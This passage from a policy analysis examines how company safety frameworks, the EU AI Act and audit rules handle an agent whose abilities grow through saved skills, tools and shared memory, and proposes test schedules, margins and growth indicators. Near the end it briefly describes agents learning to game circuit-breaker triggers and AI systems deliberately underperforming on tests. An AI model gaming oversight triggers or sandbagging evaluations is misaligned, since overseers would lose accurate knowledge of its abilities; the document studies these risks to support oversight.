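Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, each report covers some internal models and every model publicly deployed as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic describes the capability and alignment evaluations, the safeguards, and anything else material to the risk.

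The next report would therefore cover the maintenance agent's model, but it might not cover the agent's 400 skills. Anthropic could decide that growth in customers' agents was material and test for it. It could also meet the reporting duty with its August evaluations, because the policy sets no deadline for replacing old results.

Reporting could also be slow. If the agent gained an important ability the day after a coverage date, the next report might not appear for about seven months, because the current report could take up to 30 days to come out and the next would follow six months later.

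Anthropic also has to publish an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed. The freight company's agent meets neither condition, since Anthropic hasn't released a new model and doesn't use the agent internally.

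Even if Anthropic ran the same agent in its own offices, the policy's wording would be awkward to apply, because it compares one model's risks with those of models already analysed. Under a literal reading, a model that Anthropic analysed in August can't be riskier than itself in December, however many skills it has gained. A broader reading would compare the current risk with the risk in the published analysis. That seems closer to the rule's purpose, but Anthropic would have to choose that reading.

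Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Scale usually means larger models or more training, and the maintenance agent grew without either.

Thresholds are hard to apply even to models that outsiders have studied closely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of the August report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing, and the maintenance agent gained all its skills in less time than that.

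### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was still using it in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

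OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering an agent system. It applies to new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A deployment change counts if the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applies. If OpenAI switched on permanent memory for all its agents, it would have a good reason to test again even if the model's weights stayed the same.

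The freight company's agent is different because OpenAI would have deployed the memory feature before September, and the agent then used it for three months. On the most natural reading, OpenAI has to evaluate a new feature when releasing it, but doesn't have to test again when one customer's agent has filled it with skills. There is also no fixed interval after which OpenAI must test again.

OpenAI assigns its risk levels to models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none reached High in AI self-improvement. An agent built on one of these models already has safeguards meant for High cyber capability, so a moderate gain in hacking wouldn't change its level. But a larger skill library could overturn a finding that a model is below a threshold, so the self-improvement result deserves more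 attention.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The maintenance agent has run for three months, but nobody has fine-tuned its model, so even the three-month interval might not apply.

The September 2025 version is more flexible. Google DeepMind intends to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and to look at any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It also tries to give models suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results reflect the systems people will build with them. Well-chosen scaffolding could reveal part of what the maintenance agent later learned. But "regularly" doesn't set a deadline for testing, and a customer who builds up a skill library hasn't created a new model.

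### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with high-risk uses. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the rules for those models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

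The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that could pose systemic risks. A developer that signs the Code must write a report on each such model before release, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the report's safety argument no longer holds.

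The Code's examples of such grounds fit drift better than any of the company triggers do. They include a material change in the model's capabilities through access to additional tools and a material change in how AI systems use the model, neither of which requires new weights. Once the developer learns of such a change, it must update the report within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed.

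The word "material" is hard to apply. If one freight company's agent becomes good at finding network weaknesses, that probably doesn't change the model's systemic risk, but it might if thousands of customers' agents do the same. A developer would have to monitor how people use the model to discover this, and could easily find out late. The developer might also rely on the exception, because a test of the bare model would show no change.

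The freight company doesn't take over the developer's duties just because its agent has grown. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold makes sense for retraining, but writing 400 skills uses no training computation.

### Substantial modification and planned changes

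The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to whole systems, so they could cover an agent's skills, tools and memory. They probably wouldn't apply to an agent that maintains office computers, but they would apply to one that ranks job applicants, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

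Suppose the freight company has a recruitment agent with the same history of 400 skills and 12 tools. Suppose also that its provider wrote in the original documents that the agent would save procedures for comparing applications, and tested what happened as it did so. The agent could keep adding those skills without a new assessment, because the Act specifically allows systems to go on learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented how the system would stay compliant.

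However, one of the new tools looks up applicants' social media accounts. If the provider did not plan for this and the extra data makes the rankings less accurate, the change is probably a substantial modification. If the freight company added the tool itself, it can become the system's provider under the Act and take on the duty to assess the system again. This is the clearest case in which the company running an agent has to repeat an evaluation.

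It is unclear whether saving a note in a text file counts as continuing to learn in this sense. The Act's preamble refers to systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, which fits saved skills well. A narrower reading that covers only changes to the model's weights would exclude self-written skills from the special treatment. They could still count as a modification if nobody planned for them.

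These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only once their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore argue that an agent that has rewritten half of its own procedures is exempt because it still has its original design.

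### Annual audits

Illinois SB 315 relies on annual audits of AI developers. Under a yearly schedule, nobody has to notice a change to trigger an audit, and a developer can't avoid one by deciding a change was immaterial. But if an audit took place just before the maintenance agent started work in September, the next would come nine months after the agent reached 400 skills.

The audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework could approve everything without running a capability test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy similarly provides for an outside review about once a year, which considers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were correct. If those procedures don't require a test of accumulated skills, failing to run one isn't a breach.

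### Who has to notice, and who can

The table applies each rule to the maintenance agent on 1 December, with the recruitment agent standing in for it under the high-risk rules.

| Rule | New evaluation now? | Who has to notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | No | Anthropic | Six months after the last thorough test |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not clearly | Anthropic | Next Risk Report, every three to six months |
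| OpenAI, version 2 | Probably not | OpenAI | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Probably not | Google DeepMind | "Regularly" |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the change is material | Model's developer | Reasonable time, with six-monthly updates for top models |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | System's provider, or the company that made the change | From December 2027 for recruitment |
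| Illinois SB 315 | Not because of the change | Developer's auditor | Annual audit |

Most of these rules depend on the model's developer, who may know very little about the maintenance agent. If the freight company uses the model over the internet, the developer receives the text of each request, which includes the few skills the harness has loaded for the task but not the hundreds left on disk. The developer may also delete requests after a while, or be unable to tell that a thousand of them came from one agent.

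The freight company has the skill folders and a list of the 12 tools. It can't see inside the tools that run on other companies' servers, and those tools can change without notice. It can read the shared memory, but the contractor keeps the transcripts that show why its agents wrote particular notes. It can't check the developer's August test because it has neither the test tasks nor a version of the model without safeguards.

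So a full test needs material from at least three organisations, and more if tool owners have to help. A hosted service can reduce the problem. Anthropic's memory stores, for example, keep the notes on the developer's own platform. But that doesn't mean anyone at Anthropic reads them, and many customers would object if they did.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides some of this work between the provider and the companies that use the system. The provider has to monitor the system after sale and can collect data from those companies. The companies have to follow the instructions, watch how the system performs, report risks to the provider, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for an agent that learns, because if the recruitment agent saved a bad rule in its first week and somebody discovered it in the eighth month, the company could already have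 deleted the log needed to explain it.

The three company frameworks impose no comparable duties on the freight company. A developer could add such duties by contract, for instance by asking large customers to report when an agent gains network access or accumulates more than a certain number of skills. This would take fairly little effort and would give the developer a reason to check the agent before the next scheduled report.

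### The case against testing every change

A rule that required a new evaluation after every saved note would be unworkable. The maintenance agent saves more than four skills a day, besides its ordinary notes. One run of Continual Learning Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in-context learning costs roughly $30, so five runs with memory and five without would cost about $300. Repeating those runs after each new skill would cost about $120,000 over three months, and the benchmark doesn't measure hacking. Tests of dangerous abilities often need experts and cost much more.

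Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If an unchanged agent failed 5 per cent of tests because of random variation, 400 tests would produce about 20 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore the results.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. It found three months too short an interval for good work, even with only a few of its own models to test. A developer with thousands of business customers couldn't thoroughly test every customer's agents four times a year.

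But this doesn't justify waiting for a new model. Besides its 400 skills, the maintenance agent gained only 12 new tools and one shared memory store. Somebody at the freight company approved or installed each of those 13 additions, and each approval or installation was an obvious time to ask whether the old test still applied. Most of the tools might need only a quick check, but the network scanner probably deserved a proper test on the day it arrived. The skills could then wait for a scheduled test, at an interval based on how quickly the agent improves.

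### Approval for changes in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A company that sells AI software for reading scans may want to improve it several times a year, and fully reviewing each update would be slow. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

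A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop and test each one, including the data it will use, the results the new version must achieve and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses their benefits and risks, both separately and together. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

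Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of bleeds in a set of test images kept out of training, and must do no worse than the old version on any brand it already supports. The company can release a version that passes to hospitals, but not one that also detects tumours, however accurate it is, because the plan only covers bleeding.

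The AI Act's treatment of planned changes follows much the same idea, and a freight company could borrow it without waiting for a law. Its plan might look like this:

- **Permitted changes:** The agent may save skills that use tools it already has. It may not add tools, widen its permissions or edit the plan.
- **Tests:** After every 50 new skills, a tester runs a saved copy of the agent on ordinary maintenance jobs, harmful requests and an isolated practice network. The agent can't learn from any of these.
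- **Limits:** If the copy breaks into a machine that the September version could not, or carries out more harmful requests than an agreed margin allows, the company restores the last approved library and tells the model's developer.

With 400 skills, this would mean eight tests in three months instead of 400. It would also catch small changes that are harmless individually but together add up to a new ability, which inspecting skills one at a time would miss.

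The comparison with medicine has limits. A device maker usually decides when to release an update and can test it first, whereas an agent may use a new skill a minute after saving it. The freight company could quarantine new skills until the next test, but the agent would then go days or weeks without using what it had recently learned. The company could instead quarantine only skills that touch passwords or access settings. Testers can also measure a scanner's accuracy against known diagnoses, while it's much harder to list every way an agent might misuse a network.

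The shared memory would be the weakest part of the plan, because procedures from the contractor's agents wouldn't count towards the 50 new skills. The freight company would have to make its agent's copy of the memory read-only between tests, or persuade the contractor to accept the same limits.

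## Setting a schedule: intervals, triggers and growth indicators

The freight company's change plan calls for a test after every 50 new skills, but 50 is arbitrary. A better schedule would depend on how close the agent is to a dangerous ability, how fast it is improving and how long the company needs to respond.

### A simple rule for the interval

Suppose a tester scores the maintenance agent from 0 to 100 on breaking into practice networks, and the company has decided that an agent scoring 60 needs stricter safeguards. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Let $h$ be the gap between the agent's latest score and the threshold, $g$ the most the score can rise in a week, and $d$ the number of weeks the company needs to run a test and act on the result. If the next test begins $T$ weeks after the last one, the agent can gain up to $g(T + d)$ points before the company has responded.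 To respond before the agent reaches the threshold, the company needs

$$g(T + d) \le h, \quad \text{so} \quad T \le \frac{h}{g} - d$$

On 1 September the agent scores 36, which leaves a gap of 24 points. If it can gain 2 points a week and the company needs three weeks to test and respond, the next test must begin within $24/2 - 3 = 9$ weeks.

If the agent can gain 4 points a week, the limit falls to $24/4 - 3 = 3$ weeks. Doubling the growth rate cuts the limit by two-thirds because the company still needs three weeks to respond. At 8 points a week, the limit is zero, so the company would need the stricter safeguards immediately. At 4 points a week, cutting the response time from three weeks to one would extend the limit from three weeks to five.

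The company has to recalculate the limit after each test. If the agent scores 46 in week 9, the gap is 14 points and the next test must begin within four weeks. The four weeks start on the date of the snapshot, not the date the report arrives, because the agent keeps learning while the testers work.

Choosing $g$ is the hardest part. It has to be an upper limit, but the company's records only show how fast the agent has improved so far. An agent that has never gained more than 2 points in a week could still gain 3 next week.

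The rule fails when the score jumps suddenly. Suppose the agent gains 2 points a week and reaches 46 after five weeks. The company then installs the network scanner, which raises the score by 15 points to 61 in an afternoon. The scheduled test begins four weeks later and the response takes another three, so the agent spends seven weeks above the threshold without the right safeguards. Jumps of this size happen on benchmarks. For example, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points by changing two settings.

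The company could allow for a jump by subtracting a safety margin, $b$, from the gap:

$$T \le \frac{h - b}{g} - d$$

A margin of 15 points gives $9/2 - 3 = 1.5$ weeks, so the company would have to test roughly every ten days to guard against a jump that might never happen. Testing whenever somebody installs a tool would be less work, but that only works for jumps with a visible cause.

### How large the margin should be

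The usual historical argument for a margin comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews ways of improving a model after its main training, such as better prompts, new tools and agent scaffolding. To compare these methods, it estimates each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. The gain was above 5 for most of the methods and above 20 for some.

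Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The agent design LATS let GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, though it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model could do, so developers should apply safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. One way is to set a low pass mark for the test, and they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time. They also suggest that developers who monitor how customers use a model could manage with a smaller safety margin.

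This is a good argument for having a margin but a poor guide to its size. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which may favour the methods they promote. Their estimates are especially rough for agents, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code, so there is often no baseline for comparison. Some of the methods also involve fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. To convert a compute-equivalent gain into points on a hacking test, the freight company would also need to know how much extra training raises that score.

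*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a newer, informal estimate by Anthropic that such methods make models about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, these methods would take about 15 months to produce the fourfold increase in effective compute that once triggered a new test at Anthropic. But the estimate covers new techniques across the industry, and a single agent's skill library could grow much faster or add nothing.

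Recent studies disagree about how much the software around a model, called the harness, still matters. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in results, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent.

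Other studies found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace on GAIA in which changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 28 points. On the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most.

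Some of the larger differences may come from how the researchers ran the tests. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used harnesses on real software bugs. Swapping the harness changed the result on a median of 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same system unchanged. They also cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent when poorly connected to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent when properly connected.

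The kind of task probably matters too. A capable model can fix many bugs with little more than a command line, but an agent does better at an unfamiliar puzzle game if it keeps track of what it has learned. Breaking into an unfamiliar network seems closer to the puzzle game, so the small effects in coding tests don't justify a small margin. None of these comparisons shows what months of accumulated experience would add.

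Before release, the freight company could get a more relevant figure by letting a copy of the agent learn from several months of old maintenance jobs. The copy's improvement would suggest how large a margin to use, although it wouldn't reflect tools the company hasn't thought of installing. Developers could also state their margins more clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25 per cent for how it accounted for improvements after training, and suggested that the company state the size of its buffer. The same framework scored zero on whether it linked the frequency of tests to increases in effective compute.

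### When the test itself misses something

The interval rule also assumes that the latest score is accurate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests miss some abilities. They put all dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that an AI system can pass only tests at or below its true level, $y_t$. The tester's estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which the system passes a test. The chance that this estimate is no higher than a given level $y$ is

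$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. The better the tests are between $y$ and the true level, the less likely they are to miss everything in that range.

Bova and colleagues illustrated this with an AI system that rose one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive tests detected the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps, and the weaker ones after 1.5. When both sets became much less sensitive above level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing was about 10 per cent with the more sensitive tests and 40 per cent with the weaker ones.

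Poor tests can therefore make the interval rule unsafe even if $g$ is correct. With constant sensitivity $k$, the model's estimate ends up about $1/k$ levels too low on average. The reported results fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which give errors of about half a level and two levels. If each level is worth 10 points on the freight company's scale, the agent's true score would be about 5 or 20 points above its measured score. A margin of 5 points gives an interval of 6.5 weeks, while a margin of 20 gives $4/2 - 3 = -1$ week, so the company should already have started the next test. Better tests could recover part of their cost by letting the company test less often.

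The model also helps testers choose which tests to build. Tests close to the system's present level can become too easy as it improves, but testers who only build tests around the danger threshold can't see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds. For the maintenance agent, that would mean building some tasks slightly beyond its present ability and others at or above a score of 60.

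They also argue that a late start makes testing more expensive, because testers have less time to build the same tests and less information about how fast the system has been improving. Snapshots can partly fill in that missing information. If the freight company builds its practice network in December but saved a copy of the agent in September, it can test both versions and estimate how much the agent improved between them.

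The numbers in these simulations are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered real tests by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, but found the tests' sensitivity too hard to infer. Their model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that estimates never fall, although an agent with a poorly maintained library can get worse.

### Which signs of growth to track

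Between full evaluations, the company can track growth indicators that take less work to measure. The most direct is the agent's score on a fixed set of test tasks that it never sees in its ordinary work. But small sets give noisy results. In Liu and Han's study, 45 tasks would reveal a 12-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a difference of about 5 points four times in five. If the maintenance agent's tests were equally noisy, it could gain 2 points a week for six weeks before a 45-task test had an even chance of detecting the gain.

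A score can also rise because the answers have leaked. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of trials. The researchers discarded these runs and cut off the internet. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the computing budget, the feedback and the rules for submitting answers are also part of what a test measures. If the company doubles the budget between two tests, it can't tell how much of a rise came from the agent's experience. A flat score can also mislead, because a larger budget might reveal an improvement. Fixed tasks can't show changes in abilities they don't cover.

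The gain over a stateless baseline is the difference between two noisy scores, so it is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score if their errors are independent and similar in size. It can also stay flat while the agent becomes more dangerous, because a model update may improve the agent and the baseline by the same amount. A new tool can have the same effect if the tester clears the baseline's notes and skills but leaves the tool installed. The company should therefore use the agent's raw score to judge danger and the gain to find out where an improvement came from.

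Reuse of skills on new tasks is easy to count from the agent's logs, and it can be an early sign of transfer. But an agent may often reuse a skill that hurts its performance, and Lei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on new tasks with its own skills than without them. Low reuse doesn't rule out drift later, because a better search method could lead the agent to use dormant skills.

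The rate of new tools can reveal a sudden expansion in what the agent can do. But one network scanner may matter more than 94 social media tools, so the company also needs to look at what each tool does. Public counts are even harder to interpret. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, tracks the servers that AI agents helped create, using evidence such as a coding agent's name among a project's authors. It notes that agents able to write reliable tools on the spot might publish fewer of them, so the public count could fall as agents improve. A company's own log can also miss tools that an agent writes but doesn't save. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, Hermes wrote many useful scripts without saving them as tools.

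New permissions are probably the best trigger for a test, because they are easy to record and a person usually has to approve them. Many new permissions will be harmless, such as access to a folder of printer manuals. The main weakness of this trigger is that an agent can improve a lot within its existing permissions, as Memento-Skills did.

Library size is the weakest indicator, as the notes from Pokémon Red showed. Merging duplicate skills can improve a library while making it smaller. The count is still a useful reminder to retest, because an agent that has saved 50 skills since its last test is no longer the version that was tested, whether or not it has improved.

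Conflicting indicators can also be useful. If the maintenance agent's score rises by 15 points in a week when it gained no tools and few skills, the company should check for leaked answers, a model update, or a change to a tool hosted on someone else's server.

### Growth in a group of agents

These indicators can all miss an ability that a group of agents has but no single agent does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers an extreme version of this problem. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely can, might first emerge from a network of narrower agents, which it calls "patchwork AGI". In a simple example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a coordinator writes the financial report.

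The group could improve gradually as its members gain skills, or suddenly if somebody introduces a coordinator that assigns tasks better. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the sudden improvement, because the other agents wouldn't have changed. The freight company faces a small version of this risk, because its maintenance agent might have the locations of the faulty access settings while the contractor's agents have the tools to exploit them.

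Tomašev and colleagues point out that patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so evaluators may need to monitor trends as well as fixed thresholds. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming stable, closely connected clusters.

They also propose circuit breakers, similar to the rules that pause trading when a stock market falls too fast. A rapid rise in the number of new tools or a surge in transactions between agents could trigger one. The response might range from limiting particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. A sudden rise in benchmark scores could also put an agent in quarantine.

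A breaker based on the number of new tools would be easy to build but hard to set correctly. The RADAAR plugin would add 94 tools at once and could trigger the breaker for no good reason, while an agent that added one dangerous tool a month would probably never trigger it. For a single company, a burst of new tools seems a better reason for a quick check than for an automatic shutdown.

The paper also calls for periodic recertification as benchmarks improve. This would help with a problem the interval rule doesn't address. Even if the agent hasn't changed, an old safety result can become inadequate when testers discover a better way to find dangerous abilities.

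Another proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues, is to change the metrics and keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do, to prevent agents from gaming the rules. An agent that knows a breaker stops it after 100 transactions a minute, for example, might learn to make 99. Agents with memories might still work out the triggers, because they could save a note about what they were doing each time a breaker stopped them, and enough notes might reveal the rule. This could happen without any intention to deceive, since a procedure that avoids interruptions would succeed more often, and a library that keeps successful skills would tend to keep it.

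These proposals are all untested. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need development, and they offer no experiment showing that the rate of new tools predicts danger or that a circuit breaker would act in time.

### An example schedule

The freight company could combine the interval rule, the indicators and some of these proposals into one schedule. The costs in the table are invented, but $20,000 for a full evaluation is close to the $19,000 that ARC Prize reports for one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

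| Step | When | What the company does | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Every night and before any new tool or permission | Saves the notes, skills, tools, permissions, instructions and shared memory | $1 |
| Quick check | Every week | Runs 45 held-back tasks on the latest snapshot and on a wiped copy, and reviews the logs | $90 |
| Event check | Before the agent gets a tool or permission involving networks, passwords or payments, or shares memory with new agents | Tests a copy with the change, including combinations with existing tools | $1,500 |
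| Full evaluation | At least every six weeks, or after a confirmed jump | Runs a large set of tasks several times, sends harmful requests, and has experts use the agent to attack a practice network | $20,000 |

The six-week limit comes from the interval rule with a margin of 6 points, since $(24 - 6)/2 - 3 = 6$. The margin covers errors in the test, and the event checks deal with jumps from new tools. If the score on a full evaluation is 54 or more, the company restores the last approved snapshot and tells the model's developer.

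Under this schedule, the company would test the network scanner on a copy of the agent in week 5. The copy would score 61, and the company could refuse the scanner or restrict it to a few machines before the working agent used it. With the interval rule alone, the agent stayed above the threshold for seven weeks after the same jump.

After restoring a snapshot, the company should let the agent resume learning, then rerun the test the agent failed. This is in line with the follow-up testing that Chen and colleagues call for.

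A year with 12 event checks and nine full evaluations would cost about $203,000. The full evaluations account for $180,000 of this, far more than most companies would spend on an agent that maintains office computers. Several companies using the same agent could share the cost of building the tests, but each would still have to test its own copy's skills and tools.

The company could also reduce the cost by changing the agent. If it reviewed every skill that involves passwords or access settings, and that halved the maximum growth to 1 point a week, the interval would rise from 6 weeks to $18/1 - 3 = 15$ weeks. It would then need three or four full evaluations a year instead of nine. Removing a permission could lower the agent's score, which would widen the gap and lengthen the interval further.

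Quick checks involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed jumps. If a weekly check raised an alarm 5 per cent of the time for an unchanged agent, the company would get two or three false alarms a year. Requiring a second check to confirm the alarm before starting a full evaluation would reduce this to about one in eight years, provided the errors were independent. But if each check had only an even chance of detecting a 12-point rise, both would detect it in only a quarter of weeks, and the rise would have almost a one-in-three chance of going unnoticed for four weeks. Using more tasks would help more than repeating a small test, though it would cost more.

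The schedule would miss some changes. A tool on somebody else's server could improve without any event at the freight company. The agent could write a dangerous script for one job and never save it. It might also do worse in tests than in ordinary work because the practice network is unrealistic or because, as Bova and colleagues warn, some AI systems may deliberately underperform. If the developer retires the model, old snapshots become less useful because the company can no longer run the agent exactly as it was.

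The contractor's agents are another gap. To find out what they and the maintenance agent could do together, a tester would need snapshots from both companies and permission to run them on the same practice network. The contractor might refuse, because its agents' memories could contain details about other customers' computers.
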